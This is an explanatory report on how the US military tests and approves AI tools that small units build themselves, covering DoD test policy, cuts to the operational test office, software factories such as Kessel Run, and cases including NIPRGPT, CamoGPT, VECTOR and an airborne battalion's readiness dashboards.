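# Safety assurance when small military units build their own AI tools

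## How military AI is normally tested, and what changes when units build it

Test and evaluation (T&E) is the work of measuring what a system does and judging whether that is good enough for its use. Armed forces test aircraft, radios and software before troops depend on them. In the United States, the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025, is responsible for this work. Its test organisations developed to test things the Pentagon buys. In the last few years, soldiers and small staffs have begun to make their own AI tools. A locally built tool here means an application, agent or model that a unit makes for its own use outside any acquisition programme. An agent is a language model set up with instructions, data and software tools to carry out a task in several steps.

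The military's test system is poorly suited to tools that units build themselves. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which governs operational testing, applies to systems that come through an acquisition process. Test planning starts alongside the acquisition strategy so that testers can help shape measurable requirements, the contract and a master test plan. The armed service concerned has to fund the tests. A captain who builds an app over a weekend has no programme office and no test budget. Usually there is no written requirement either, which may be the worst gap, because without one a tester cannot show that the tool falls short.

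The system is also designed for a small number of programmes. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), says that the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent overseer of operational testing, had 173 programmes on its oversight list in fiscal 2025. Each needs its own evaluation. In *Solving The Wrong Problem*, Bader (2026) compares the Army Test and Evaluation Command, where he works as an evaluator, to a custom engineering shop. The programmes it tests have staff and money, yet Bader says its evaluation plans go out of date as soon as officials sign them, because schedules slip and test articles break.

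### The checks that a conventional system meets

Different people review different aspects of a system that the Pentagon buys. For cybersecurity, the system needs an authority to operate, which is an official's formal acceptance of the risk it poses to a military network and its data. Joyce (2026), an Army strategist who teaches at the Command and General Staff College, writes in *Every Soldier a Software Builder* that this approval takes months or years. Soldiers who build on an approved platform avoid the wait, Joyce explains, because their tool receives an inherited approval from the platform, with no separate review.

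Test and evaluation checks whether a system works. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system, and operational testing puts it in front of trained users in realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Each service has an agency for operational testing, and the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) oversees the programmes on its list. The difference between developmental and operational testing matters because a weapon can meet its technical specification and still be of little use in combat, as POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains. Engineers make a related distinction between verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification meets the real need. Validation should be a strength of locally built tools, since the builder is usually the person with the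 need, but verification is close to impossible when there is no specification.

The Department of Defense has a further rulebook for AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), and much of it concerns data. Developers train a model on one set of examples and tune it on another. They share a test set with the testers so that both measure the same thing. The testers also withhold an independent set from the developers. It has no examples in common with the other sets and includes unfamiliar and erroneous inputs. Developers who have seen the test data can, even in good faith, build a system that passes the test but does little else. In a unit where one sergeant builds, tests and uses the tool, no test data can be withheld from the developer.

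The manual also has testers evaluate the model as part of the whole system, including its operators. This is sensible because a model's technical scores may not reflect how well it performs in operations, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) pointed out. But the manual will not apply to generative AI, the technology behind every agent, until test procedures for it mature. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* likewise describes developmental testing methods for AI as "still emerging."

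The remaining checks are legal and responsible-AI review. Military lawyers judge whether the intended use is lawful. Responsible-AI reviewers look at a tool's purpose, data, possible harms, accountability and human control to judge whether it should be fielded in its current form. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, says that the Chief Digital and AI Office writes the guidance and the services and agencies carry it out, so no central office does every review. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. That month, the Pentagon counted 378 AI use cases. Directive 3000.09 also requires top officials to approve certain autonomous weapons.

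A tool can have the cybersecurity approval without having passed any other check. VECTOR was an app that a non-commissioned officer built on Army Vantage, an approved data platform from the company Palantir, to help soldiers write evaluations and prepare for promotion boards. A message advertising it promised insights from historical promotion-board data. According to DefenseScoop's *Meet VECTOR*, an Army spokesperson denied that the app had access to such data. The Army suspended it pending a compliance review. If the spokesperson was right, VECTOR could not provide the insights soldiers had been promised, a problem the platform's cybersecurity approval did not cover.

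### Five kinds of locally built tool

How hard a tool is to test depends heavily on what it is built from. Dashboards and low-code apps, which users assemble from ready-made blocks, are at the easy end. Their faults are ordinary ones, such as a formula that counts vehicles under repair as ready, or a data feed that stops while the screen keeps showing last Tuesday's data. The same input always gives the same output, so the test can be short. Someone works out a few dozen cases by hand, including awkward ones, compares the results with the tool's, and repeats the test when a data source changes. But soldiers change posts, so there may be no one left to do this, and Joyce expects even useful tools to decay without an owner.

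Agents are harder to test because a language model's output can vary from run to run. An agent may cite a regulation that does not exist, miss the one paragraph that matters, or act on an instruction that an adversary has hidden in a document. One good answer is little evidence that it is reliable. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of *n* clean tries in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Twenty clean runs are therefore still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 14 per cent. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a failure, and the runs have to resemble real use for the estimate to be valid. A test of an agent therefore has to measure its failure rate over many realistic and hostile inputs. It also has to include regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change to see whether anything that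 worked has broken. These are needed even when the unit has changed nothing itself, because a vendor can replace the underlying model while the prompts stay the same.

When a unit uses AI to write code, it may end up with a program that nobody in the unit can read. Such code tends to work on the case its author had in mind. Problems come from rare inputs, security holes, and outside components that the model added. If the same model writes both the program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. A convincing test needs expected results from a person who knows the task, as well as a security scan and a list of components. Code that runs outside an approved platform also can't inherit that platform's approval. Joyce leaves AI-assisted coding out of his scheme for governing soldier-built tools because it "raises separate governance questions".

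A unit can also retrain an existing model on its own data, such as images of vehicles in the terrain where it operates. Mislabelled images will introduce errors, and a model that improves on local scenes can get worse elsewhere. If retraining raises overall accuracy from 90 to 93 per cent, for example, the model may still miss a type of ambulance it used to recognise. Testers therefore have to compare the old and new versions category by category, on images the trainers have not used, including some from other seasons and places. The Department of Defense manual on AI testing adds that training twice on the same data can produce two different models, and that testers have to consider what happens when engineers compress a model to run on other hardware.

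Software that forms part of a weapon, such as a program that keeps a drone on its target, is the hardest to test. An error can kill the wrong people. The software may pass every bench test and then fail when the camera shakes, when jamming cuts the link, or when the operator trusts it too much. It therefore has to be tested in the complete weapon, with trained operators, in the weather and against the countermeasures it will meet. The Department of Defense instruction requires this for weapons that the Pentagon buys. Such testing needs ranges, targets and instruments that a battalion seldom owns.

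This order reflects how hard the tools are to test, which does not always match how much damage they can do. A simple dashboard that shows a commander which companies have ammunition can do more damage than a sophisticated agent that drafts award citations.

### Why building moved to the units

Over the past decade the Pentagon's software factories, teams with a shared toolchain that builds, scans, tests and releases software automatically, showed that service members can write useful programs. The wider change was less deliberate, according to Joyce. The Army fielded platforms such as Vantage so that staffs could analyse data, and the platforms also included tools for building applications. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's site for commercial language models, let soldiers make agents. The data access and security approvals were already in place.

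Language models removed much of the remaining need for programming skill. Bader, for example, tests systems for a living, and his team won the Army test command's AI contest in 2025 with a tool that drafts evaluation plans. He learned the platform through late-night experiments and online tutorials, and writes that soldiers no longer need to wait for a development team. Joyce is less sure that the barrier has gone. In his teaching, he finds the platforms still too hard for ordinary operational soldiers because their makers designed them for data specialists.

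On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) ordering the whole department to become an "AI-first" force. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He wants small, accountable teams to compete with one another, and he wants continuous field experiments with feedback from operators within days. The seven lead projects meant to set the pace include GenAI.mil, for some three million civilian and military personnel, and one that pairs elite combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting.

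Hegseth's memo treats testing mainly as an obstacle. It lists authorities to operate, and "test and evaluation and certification", among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. In a speech, Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not based on statute. It cannot waive DOT&E's oversight of operational testing for large programmes, because the law requires it. But an app that a sergeant builds for nothing falls below any cost threshold, so probably only rules that the board can waive apply to it.

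Hegseth's memo also requires that vendors' newest models reach troops within 30 days of public release. The model beneath a locally built agent could therefore change many times a year, and each change calls for another regression test. The memo also orders metrics for deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, and future funding is to depend mainly on the last two. It sets no metric for how often a tool is wrong, so a popular tool with an unnoticed error would still score well on usage.

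There are good reasons to be impatient with the normal test process. In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with leading practice in product development, which is to involve testers early, test repeatedly and collect user feedback throughout. The policies for the software and urgent-need pathways reflected some of this, but the policies for the pathways that receive most weapons funding largely did not. Soldiers who build their own tools get user feedback by default, but they do not automatically get a measurement of how well the tools work, and a user who likes a tool may be slow to notice that it drops one record in fifty.

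### The cut to the independent tester

By the time of the strategy memo, Hegseth had already shrunk DOT&E, the office that independently oversees the Pentagon's operational testing. In a memo of 27 May 2025, he ordered it cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), but a defense official told DefenseScoop at the time that 94 people worked there, 82 of them civilians. Some posts have since been restored. The figures in a GAO table add up to 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, a little over a third of the original 126. The cyber assessment programme has nine of its original ten posts, while land warfare has five of its original 19.

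Hegseth's stated reason was that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he projected savings of $300 million a year. According to unnamed sources in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025), another motive was that the office had planned to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defence project.

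Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging". In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent a letter demanding its reversal (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They complained that the Pentagon had never produced an analysis to justify the cut and that DOT&E's annual reports had disappeared from its website. Some former officials were less worried. They told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025) that the second opinions might get worse without any loss of safety, since the services would still run their own tests.

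The evidence so far supports the critics' concerns about capacity but does not show whether harm has resulted. DOT&E staff told GAO that they each had more programmes to cover, some in unfamiliar fields. The end of the contractor's work also cut off access to test data for about two months. The oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, though some of the programmes removed had finished testing or lost their funding. GAO concluded that the risk of undocumented shortfalls had risen. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) noted that GAO did not identify a faulty system that had reached troops.

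Locally built tools were never on DOT&E's list and would not have been added even with a full staff. The staff cut probably affects them by limiting the development of test methods. DOT&E wrote the manual on testing AI and would have to extend it to generative AI, but the reorganisation abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies. Until the manual is extended, it will have no procedure for a unit that wants to test its own agent properly.

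## Software factories: one approved pipeline for many teams

Software factories spread the cost of testing and security approval over many small teams that use the same automated pipeline. Security officials approve the shared tools and working methods, so they do not have to examine every release. The factories use DevSecOps, a working method in which developers, security specialists and the people who run the software form a single team. The Pentagon had 29 factories in early 2022, according to Federal News Network. *The State of DevSecOps* (2025), a review by the Department of Defense's chief information officer, counted more than 50.

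### Kessel Run and the tanker whiteboard

Kessel Run, the Air Force's first software factory, grew out of a visit to Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar in October 2016 by members of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. Colonel Brian Beachkofski, who later commanded Kessel Run, describes the visit in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the Kessel Run* (2022). The visitors found airmen planning mid-air refuelling on a whiteboard. One airman moved magnetic pucks and laminated cards around a taped grid while another entered the data in a spreadsheet. The commander of the base's air operations centre said his biggest worry was that somebody would erase the board. A late change could also force the airmen to wipe it and start again, an officer told Air & Space Forces Magazine.

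The Air Force had been trying to replace the centre's software for ten years. By autumn 2016 the contractor, Northrop Grumman, was three years behind schedule, the estimated development cost had doubled to $745 million, and it had delivered no code to the field. Raj Shah of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, gave a small team $1 million to try a different approach. The team sat beside the planners, and within four months, by April 2017, the planners were using its program, Jigsaw. When a planner drops an icon on a new location, Jigsaw calculates the tanker's remaining fuel and the available airspace. A job that had taken six people eight hours now took three hours. The Air Force cancelled Northrop's programme that July and combined the Jigsaw team with two others to form Kessel Run.

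How much money Jigsaw saved is less certain. Beachkofski's figure is 400,000 to 500,000 pounds of fuel a week, worth $750,000 to $1 million. An Air Force energy official told Federal News Network that it saved about 200,000 gallons a week, or roughly 1.3 million pounds. In 2021 Kessel Run's public affairs office claimed total savings of more than $500 million since 2017 (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, *Kessel Run delivers JIGSAW to NATO forces*). Four years at Beachkofski's upper figure of $1 million a week would come to a little over $200 million. Wider use may explain some of the gap, but all these figures come from Air Force officials. Even the lowest would repay Shah's $1 million in under two weeks.

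Kessel Run releases software before it is complete, and on 24 August 2021 this caused a serious failure. Planners in Qatar were scheduling the evacuation flights from Kabul with Slapshot, Kessel Run's tool for planning other air missions, when the page stopped loading. The developers had designed Slapshot for a normal number of missions and had postponed the work of handling five times as many until the next summer, but the evacuation multiplied the number by ten within days.

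Teams in Boston and Qatar cleared a full disk, doubled the computing power and added a feature that split the display into smaller groups of missions. About 12 hours after the response began, users confirmed that Slapshot worked again. Beachkofski treats the response as the best proof of the factory model, and few contractors could have shipped a new feature in a morning. But a load test at ten times the normal traffic would have exposed the problem before the operation, so Kessel Run in effect did part of its operational testing while the operation was under way.

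### Where the factories stand now

In March 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF’s Software Startup, Kessel Run, Pivots ‘Back to the Future’* reported that Kessel Run was giving up its small teams of airmen and civilian coders, who had worked beside contractors paid by the hour. Government engineers would manage development by vendors, which is closer to the conventional arrangement. Some airmen still write code there. Blumenstein (2026), in *C3BM launches software developer student pipeline*, described a training course whose students included Kessel Run developers. In February 2026, Kessel Run announced a next generation of air operations centres that would use AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center*. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center reported that Kessel Run got a new leader in June 2026.

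The Army and Marine Corps software factories put more weight on training service members to build software themselves. The chief information officer's review describes factories of this kind as incubators that take in people with less experience, teach them to write code and run a pipeline, and send them back to their own organisations. One such programme, Tron, trained many of the staff of an airborne data warfare centre. The Army factory also charges other organisations for services such as app development. In March 2026 Joyce described it as still operating and suggested it as one of the organisations that could maintain good soldier-built tools after their makers move to new posts. He listed the Marine Corps factory only among the Pentagon's earlier experiments.

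### From a code change to a running release

Suppose a developer corrects how the tanker tool estimates remaining fuel. At Kessel Run, the developer first sends the new code to a shared repository. The repository records who changed which lines and when, so the team can trace a bad estimate to a particular change and undo it.

Next the pipeline builds the program by turning the code into a package that a computer can run. Kessel Run's packages are immutable, so any change after the build requires a new package. A good build system also writes a provenance record of the code and process that produced the package. A cryptographic signature lets anyone check later that the package on a server is the one the factory built.

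Most programs contain a lot of other people's code, so the pipeline then lists each program's components in a software bill of materials. The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* tells factories to keep an archive of these lists. When a researcher publishes a new vulnerability in a common library, the factory can search the archive for every product that contains that library, so engineers don't have to inspect each program.

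The pipeline then runs two kinds of scan. A static scan reads the code without running it and looks for known mistakes, such as a password left in the code. A dynamic scan runs the program and attacks it from outside, such as by entering a database command into a field meant for a name. Each scan produces a list of weaknesses that the team has to fix or explain. Neither is likely to detect a mistake such as confusing pounds of fuel with gallons.

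Automated tests can catch that error. They run the program on cases with known answers and compare the results, so someone must work out the correct fuel figure in advance. Kessel Run also places each new version in a staging environment, a copy of the real setting, to see whether it still works with the other applications. The record lists that version's passes and failures. Because the tests are automatic, running a regression test after every change takes almost no extra effort.

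A deployment tool then moves the package into use and logs which version runs where. In 2022, Kessel Run supplied ten separate environments, because its users worked on unclassified, secret and top secret networks and shared some of them with allies. A change took eight hours on average to get from developers to users. Much of that time went into burning CDs, carrying them to the classified networks and scanning everything again. Even so, the factory released code every 3.3 hours on average.

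Once the software is running, monitoring tools record traffic, errors and suspicious activity, and alert staff when something looks wrong. During the Kabul outage, the platform team saw delays spike seven minutes after the call began. These records make up the factory's assurance evidence.

### Approving the team instead of each release

No official could sign a new authority to operate for every release when releases come every few hours. Under continuous authorization, the official instead approves the team's process and monitoring. In February 2022, the Department of Defense's senior information security officer, David McKeown, set out three conditions for this in *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)*. The team must monitor its security controls continuously, as near to real time as it can. It must be able to respond to an attack while the attack is happening, which requires more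 than scanning and patching. It must also build its software on a platform that follows an approved design.

Under the evaluation criteria, a factory must already hold an ordinary authority to operate, with no security findings rated "High" or "Very High", before it can get continuous authorization. Assessors then examine the platform, the written procedures and the people, partly by interviewing staff and watching the dashboards work. Within 90 days, and again every year, a qualified outside team must try to break in.

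The official responsible for the system's risk takes the evidence to the information security chief of the service or agency. Together they present it to the Pentagon's chief information security officer, who decides. The approval has no expiry date, but the Pentagon can revoke it if monitoring or an outside assessment reveals poor security, if careless practice leads to an incident, or if officials become less willing to accept risk. The factory can then fall back on its ordinary authority to operate. This is sensible, since officials may be more willing to revoke approval when doing so does not shut down software that troops need. For more urgent cases, the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, announced in September 2025, lets a watch officer disconnect a system that poses a high risk.

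The services have been slow to adopt continuous authorization. Some factories had similar arrangements before 2022, though their standards varied. Three years after McKeown's memo, officials had looked at several candidates, but the chief information officer's reviewers were still waiting for the services to nominate factories that met the updated criteria.

### When a second organisation uses the evidence

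When a factory runs its software in its own environment, one approval can cover everything. Other factories send their software elsewhere, such as the Navy's Forge, which builds software for ships that each have their own authority to operate. If every ship's security officials repeated the factory's tests, the Navy would lose much of the time the pipeline had saved.

Reciprocity is meant to prevent this. The second organisation's official reads the first one's scans, component list and account of remaining risks, accepts what still applies, and examines only what differs in the new setting. But interviewees complained to the chief information officer's staff that officials often refused to accept another service's work or did not know when they could. One approval across two services took several months. In May 2024 the deputy secretary of defense made acceptance the default "except when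 cybersecurity risk is too great" and told the services to send disputes to the Pentagon's chief information officer.

In *Outpaced*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) concluded that reciprocity still falls short. This is partly because an authority to operate applies to a combination of people, procedures and technology on a particular mission, so the same program needs a new approval when another unit uses it for something else. Carroll wants the Pentagon to presume that an approved system is adequate everywhere, with exceptions such as nuclear command systems. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), also known as Instruction 8430.01, partly moves towards this by directing officials to accept standard machine-readable evidence.

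Delay in approving software can itself be dangerous. A former intelligence officer whom Carroll quotes believed that "software was the reason that a bunch of civilians had died" while critical fixes waited for approval. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Expands DevSecOps to Accelerate Software Deployment*, a Pentagon official said that engineers can change the F-35 fighter's software in an hour or two, but the change goes into production two years later. Carroll also searched public and internal government records for data on how long approvals take and found no benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell whether any reform has helped.

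### What auditors found, and the factories' reply

The audits deal mostly with management. GAO's *Software Acquisition* (2023) found that the Pentagon had at least partly carried out all 17 recommendations from two advisory boards for modernising military software, but 13 still had actions outstanding. For example, the Pentagon had improved training but had not created a cadre of software developers. Officials replied that they had met the intent of the recommendations and that some remaining actions were impractical or out of date. GAO had also reported in 2021 that the Pentagon had not yet gathered the data or developed the tools it needed to oversee programmes on its faster route for buying software.

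Another GAO review, which the technology news site The Stack reported, covered 21 Pentagon IT programmes. Ten said they developed software in short cycles, a method promoted mainly for its constant feedback from users. Four of those ten did not use the required measures of progress and customer satisfaction, or could not document that they did.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Management of Software Applications* reported in December 2018 that none of the Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force commands it reviewed had an accurate inventory of their software. Only one had a process for removing duplicate or obsolete applications that it owned. That audit covered applications in general and came before most of the factories, but in 2025 the chief information officer's staff were still compiling a list of factories through surveys and meetings. They reported that factories could not yet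 model their spending properly, and they cited a RAND study that traced Kessel Run's money to at least five budget lines. When fewer customers sign up than a factory expected, early customers can face much larger bills.

None of this shows whether factories produce better software. In its 2023 report, GAO assessed how far the Pentagon had followed the boards' advice and whether it was ready for further reform, not how often the software fails. DOT&E has reason to look at a factory mainly when a programme on its oversight list depends on it. Much of the case for factories therefore rests on success stories like Jigsaw's, usually told by the people who ran the project.

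On duplication, factory staff told the chief information officer's team that the Pentagon tends to force consolidation when it should offer services that people want to use. They said large shared factories often cannot meet the technical needs of an unusual system, so programmes build their own pipelines. The review largely agrees. It recommends against assuming a correct number of factories and suggests asking how many systems still depend on older, slower methods. This is convincing for software that has to run on a warship or an aircraft, but less so for two factories that both build web applications for office staff. The review does give an example of sensible merging, in which the Air Force Sustainment Center used its inventory to find and combine overlapping work.

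### What a pipeline can show about an AI tool

An AI model is a file, and a pipeline can handle it much like any other. The pipeline can record the model's version, scan the surrounding code, list the components, and restore the old model if the new one performs badly. But the security steps don't test whether the model's answers are right. For example, a scan may find a known security hole in a library that an image classifier uses. After the team replaces the library, the classifier may still mistake a fuel truck for a missile launcher.

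One remedy is an accuracy test that blocks any model below a set score, and Instruction 8430.01 requires performance benchmarks for AI before deployment. But a model's score depends on the test data. Suppose a detector spots 90 per cent of launchers and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of other vehicles. If half the vehicles in the test set are launchers, about 95 per cent of its alarms will be correct. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, only about 15 per cent will be correct, even though the model and its pass mark are unchanged. Somebody who knows the road therefore has to tell the testers what mix of vehicles to expect.

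Fast release cycles make the test data less reliable over time. Each time a team tests a new version on the same images and keeps the better scorer, it fits the model a little more closely to those images. Some inadequate models will also pass by luck. If such a model has a 5 per cent chance of passing each independent attempt, it has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. A fuel formula does not have this problem, because its correct answer stays the same however often the team tests it. For AI, a factory would need a withheld test set of the kind the Pentagon's AI testing manual describes, and would have to use it sparingly or keep replacing it.

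Agents are in one way better suited to a pipeline, because a machine can repeat a test 300 times overnight, which a staff officer could not do. Scoring the results is harder. A program can check whether a regulation that the agent cites exists, but a person or another language model must judge whether the agent has summarised it fairly. If a model does the judging, its own mistakes will affect the score.

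Monitoring has a similar limit. Staff at a software factory can see within minutes that a web page has slowed down, because the computer measures the delay. They can tell that a classifier has started to misidentify vehicles only if someone later finds out what the vehicles were, which often doesn't happen on operations.

Automated tests also leave out the user. To find out whether operators trust a tool too much, testers have to insert wrong answers into its output and count how many the operators catch. Factories are well placed to do this because they already work closely with users. Kessel Run had people in the Qatar operations centre every day, interviewed users continuously and tracked their satisfaction. But satisfaction is a poor measure of trust, because a very satisfied user may have stopped checking the tool's answers.

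AI also weakens the case for automatic reciprocity. A software library has the same security hole in Alaska as in Kuwait, so a second organisation can reasonably accept the first one's scan. But a model's accuracy on desert images is weak evidence of its accuracy on snow. The mission-by-mission approval that slows ordinary software is about right for accuracy results, and the second organisation should repeat the accuracy test in its own terrain even if it accepts all the other evidence.

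For a unit with its own small tool, the simplest parts of a pipeline would help most: a version history, a set of tests to repeat after each change, and a way to restore the last working version. A soldier who builds in a factory gets these by default, but an inherited approval does not guarantee them.

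## Tools that spread before review: NIPRGPT, CamoGPT, VECTOR and an airborne battalion's apps

Few units have a software factory, so a soldier with an idea for a tool usually starts with whatever platform is already on the office computer. If the tool is useful, colleagues may share it before anyone reviews it. Two experimental chatbots, a promotion-board app and a battalion's readiness dashboards spread in roughly this way between 2024 and 2026.

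### Chatbots that filled a gap

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, any service member could paste an official document into a commercial website. The Space Force temporarily banned generative AI tools on official computers in 2023 for fear of leaks, according to CoinGeek's *US Space Force bans generative AI tools to prevent data leaks*. It is hard to know how many troops used public chatbots for military work. An Army first sergeant told DefenseScoop in 2026 that it would be "naive" to think sergeants and officers were not already writing evaluations with AI, but did not say which AI tools they used.

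The U.S. Army chose not to ban generative AI generally. In its *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), Leonel Garciga, the service's chief information officer, discouraged commanders from prohibiting the technology. He made users responsible for whatever they typed into public tools and told them to "distrust and verify all outputs". Commands that wanted to build or retrain a tool with government data on a commercial network were to ask his office first and explain how they would protect the data.

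In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory gave Air Force personnel a safer substitute, NIPRGPT, a chatbot named after the Pentagon's unclassified network, NIPRNet. The laboratory's chief information officer called it a "critical bridge" until larger commercial tools got through security, according to the laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reports that more than 80,000 people tried it within three months and about 700,000 across the Pentagon had used it by the time it shut down.

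The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025. Garciga said in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025) that NIPRGPT had been good for training but he was not comfortable with its security, especially for personal information and sensitive contract data. Another Army technology official, Gabriel Chiulli, said the block was meant to establish a "governance framework" as the Army moved from experiments to full use, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

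The Air Force disagreed about the security. In its *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), published three months after the block, officials said that the chatbot had an authority to operate and was fit for operational use. They also listed what users could not enter, including classified, export-controlled, medical and personal data. That list already covered one of the two kinds of data that worried Garciga. Garciga did not say whether soldiers were ignoring the rule or the Army wanted a tool that could accept such data.

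Neither service based its case on whether the answers were right. The Air Force's FAQ describes how officials evaluated language models before adding them. It covers purchasing rules, cybersecurity requirements and attacks by a certified red team, a group that tries to break into a system to find its weaknesses, but lists no accuracy test. The 700,000 users each had to check the output themselves, with no shared record of what they found.

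NIPRGPT closed on 31 December 2025, some months earlier than planned, because the Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil on 9 December. Users had three weeks to move. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reported that the Air Force supplied no export tool and that uploaded files did not transfer automatically. Anyone with a reliable set of prompts had to copy it by hand and test it again on the new model.

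The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center began work on its own chatbot, CamoGPT, in autumn 2023 and first deployed it the following spring. By August 2025 it had 75,000 users and was still a prototype, according to Comanse (2025), in *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*. Eight people maintained it, five of them contractors. They hosted open models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral on both the unclassified network and a classified one, and did not train models themselves. The Army had already used the prototype for a consequential task, searching its training materials for diversity content to remove, as reported in WIRED's *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials*.

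An Army spokesperson later said that CamoGPT "gained traction in the absence of" an official platform and returned to research once the Army had one, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out*. That platform, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, opened in May 2025. The return to research was probably less clear-cut than the spokesperson suggested. Three months after the Workspace opened, Comanse found the CamoGPT team trying to turn the chatbot into a regular acquisition programme, which would have brought it closer to the normal test system. In January 2026 thousands of people reportedly still used it every day. A research label is reasonable for a tool with a few dozen volunteers, but not for one that thousands of staff rely on for routine work.

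The official replacement did not come with a published error rate either. In the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025), an announcement generated from prompts by the Workspace itself, Chiulli said the Army had used the tool to update 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week. At ten minutes each, this would have taken people 50,000 hours. Checking every description would take just as long, but checking a random sample of 1,800 would take about 300 hours. If about 5 per cent of the descriptions were wrong, or 15,000 in total, that sample would measure the error rate to within about one percentage point.

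### VECTOR and the promotion board

VECTOR, the promotion app described earlier, came from one non-commissioned officer, whereas the chatbots came from research organisations with their own engineers. In February 2026 a message promoting VECTOR circulated among soldiers and on social media, with a promise to "revolutionize" the way soldiers managed their careers, DefenseScoop reported. According to the message, the app would build a profile from a soldier's rank, specialty, position and unspecified "board data", then use past board results and scoring guides to compare the soldier with peers. The promised safeguards were compliance with regulations, protection of personal information, anonymous statistics, and separate sessions so that no user could see another's data.

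The app was offline within days. Cynthia Smith, an Army spokesperson, said that the soldier had made it to give others a "better understanding of the personnel process" and that it had no access to historical or sensitive data. She did not say how many people had used it or whether the rest of the message was accurate. Carlton Haelig, a defence analyst at CNAS, said that if Smith was right, VECTOR was an experiment that was not ready for release, but if the message was right, the Army had to find out how an unapproved program had obtained promotion records.

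Later that month Garciga told DefenseScoop that VECTOR had been "briefly taken offline" to check that it met security and governance requirements. His wording implies that the tool came back online, but he gave no date, findings or list of changes, so soldiers who had read the original message had no official account of which promises were true. He also called such a review standard practice for new tools, which would mean that the review normally happens after soldiers have started using them.

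### The battalion that nobody stopped

Garciga compared VECTOR with a set of tools the Army was happy to publicise. The 319th Intelligence and Electronic Warfare Battalion, part of the 82nd Airborne Division, had been using them since October 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools*. Its chief maintenance officer, Warrant Officer Charles Davis, built them in Maven Smart System, a data and AI platform better known for helping staffs find targets. Davis, who had never used such systems before 2025, said he saw what Maven could do and "no one told me I couldn't".

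The tools combine the battalion's records of personnel, equipment and property into what its executive officer, Major Brandon Smith, called a "live snapshot". Commanders use it to judge how much of the battalion can deploy, which matters because the 82nd must be able to send troops anywhere in the world within 18 hours. The battalion's brigade has also begun to use the tools.

Davis had an advantage over any outside tester because a maintenance chief will often notice when a screen shows a broken truck as ready. That safeguard weakens as the tools spread. Another battalion may record a soldier with a temporary injury as available, or update its equipment list weekly while Davis updates his daily. The combined brigade figure would look precise but be nearly meaningless, and a brigade officer who did not build the tool would have no particular reason to suspect this.

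A useful test would take perhaps an afternoon. On an ordinary day, two companies would count their deployable soldiers and working vehicles by hand and compare the results with the tool's totals. Davis would then disconnect one data source to see whether the tool warns its users or keeps showing the old numbers. Each battalion that adopts the tool would repeat both checks on its own records. Officials told DefenseScoop that the tools saved staff work and sped up decisions, but they did not describe a comparison of this kind.

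### What a tool inherits from its platform

The U.S. Army's *Army Low-Code/No-Code Development Guidance* (2025), which Garciga signed that July, is the legal basis for building applications without a separate security approval. Under it, the official who authorises a platform is to certify it so that every application built there inherits its security controls and needs no certification or authority to operate of its own. Vantage is one of six data platforms on the approved list, which also includes the Army's Microsoft 365 software. Maven is not on the list, although Garciga later said that the battalion's tools came from "the same secure framework" as VECTOR.

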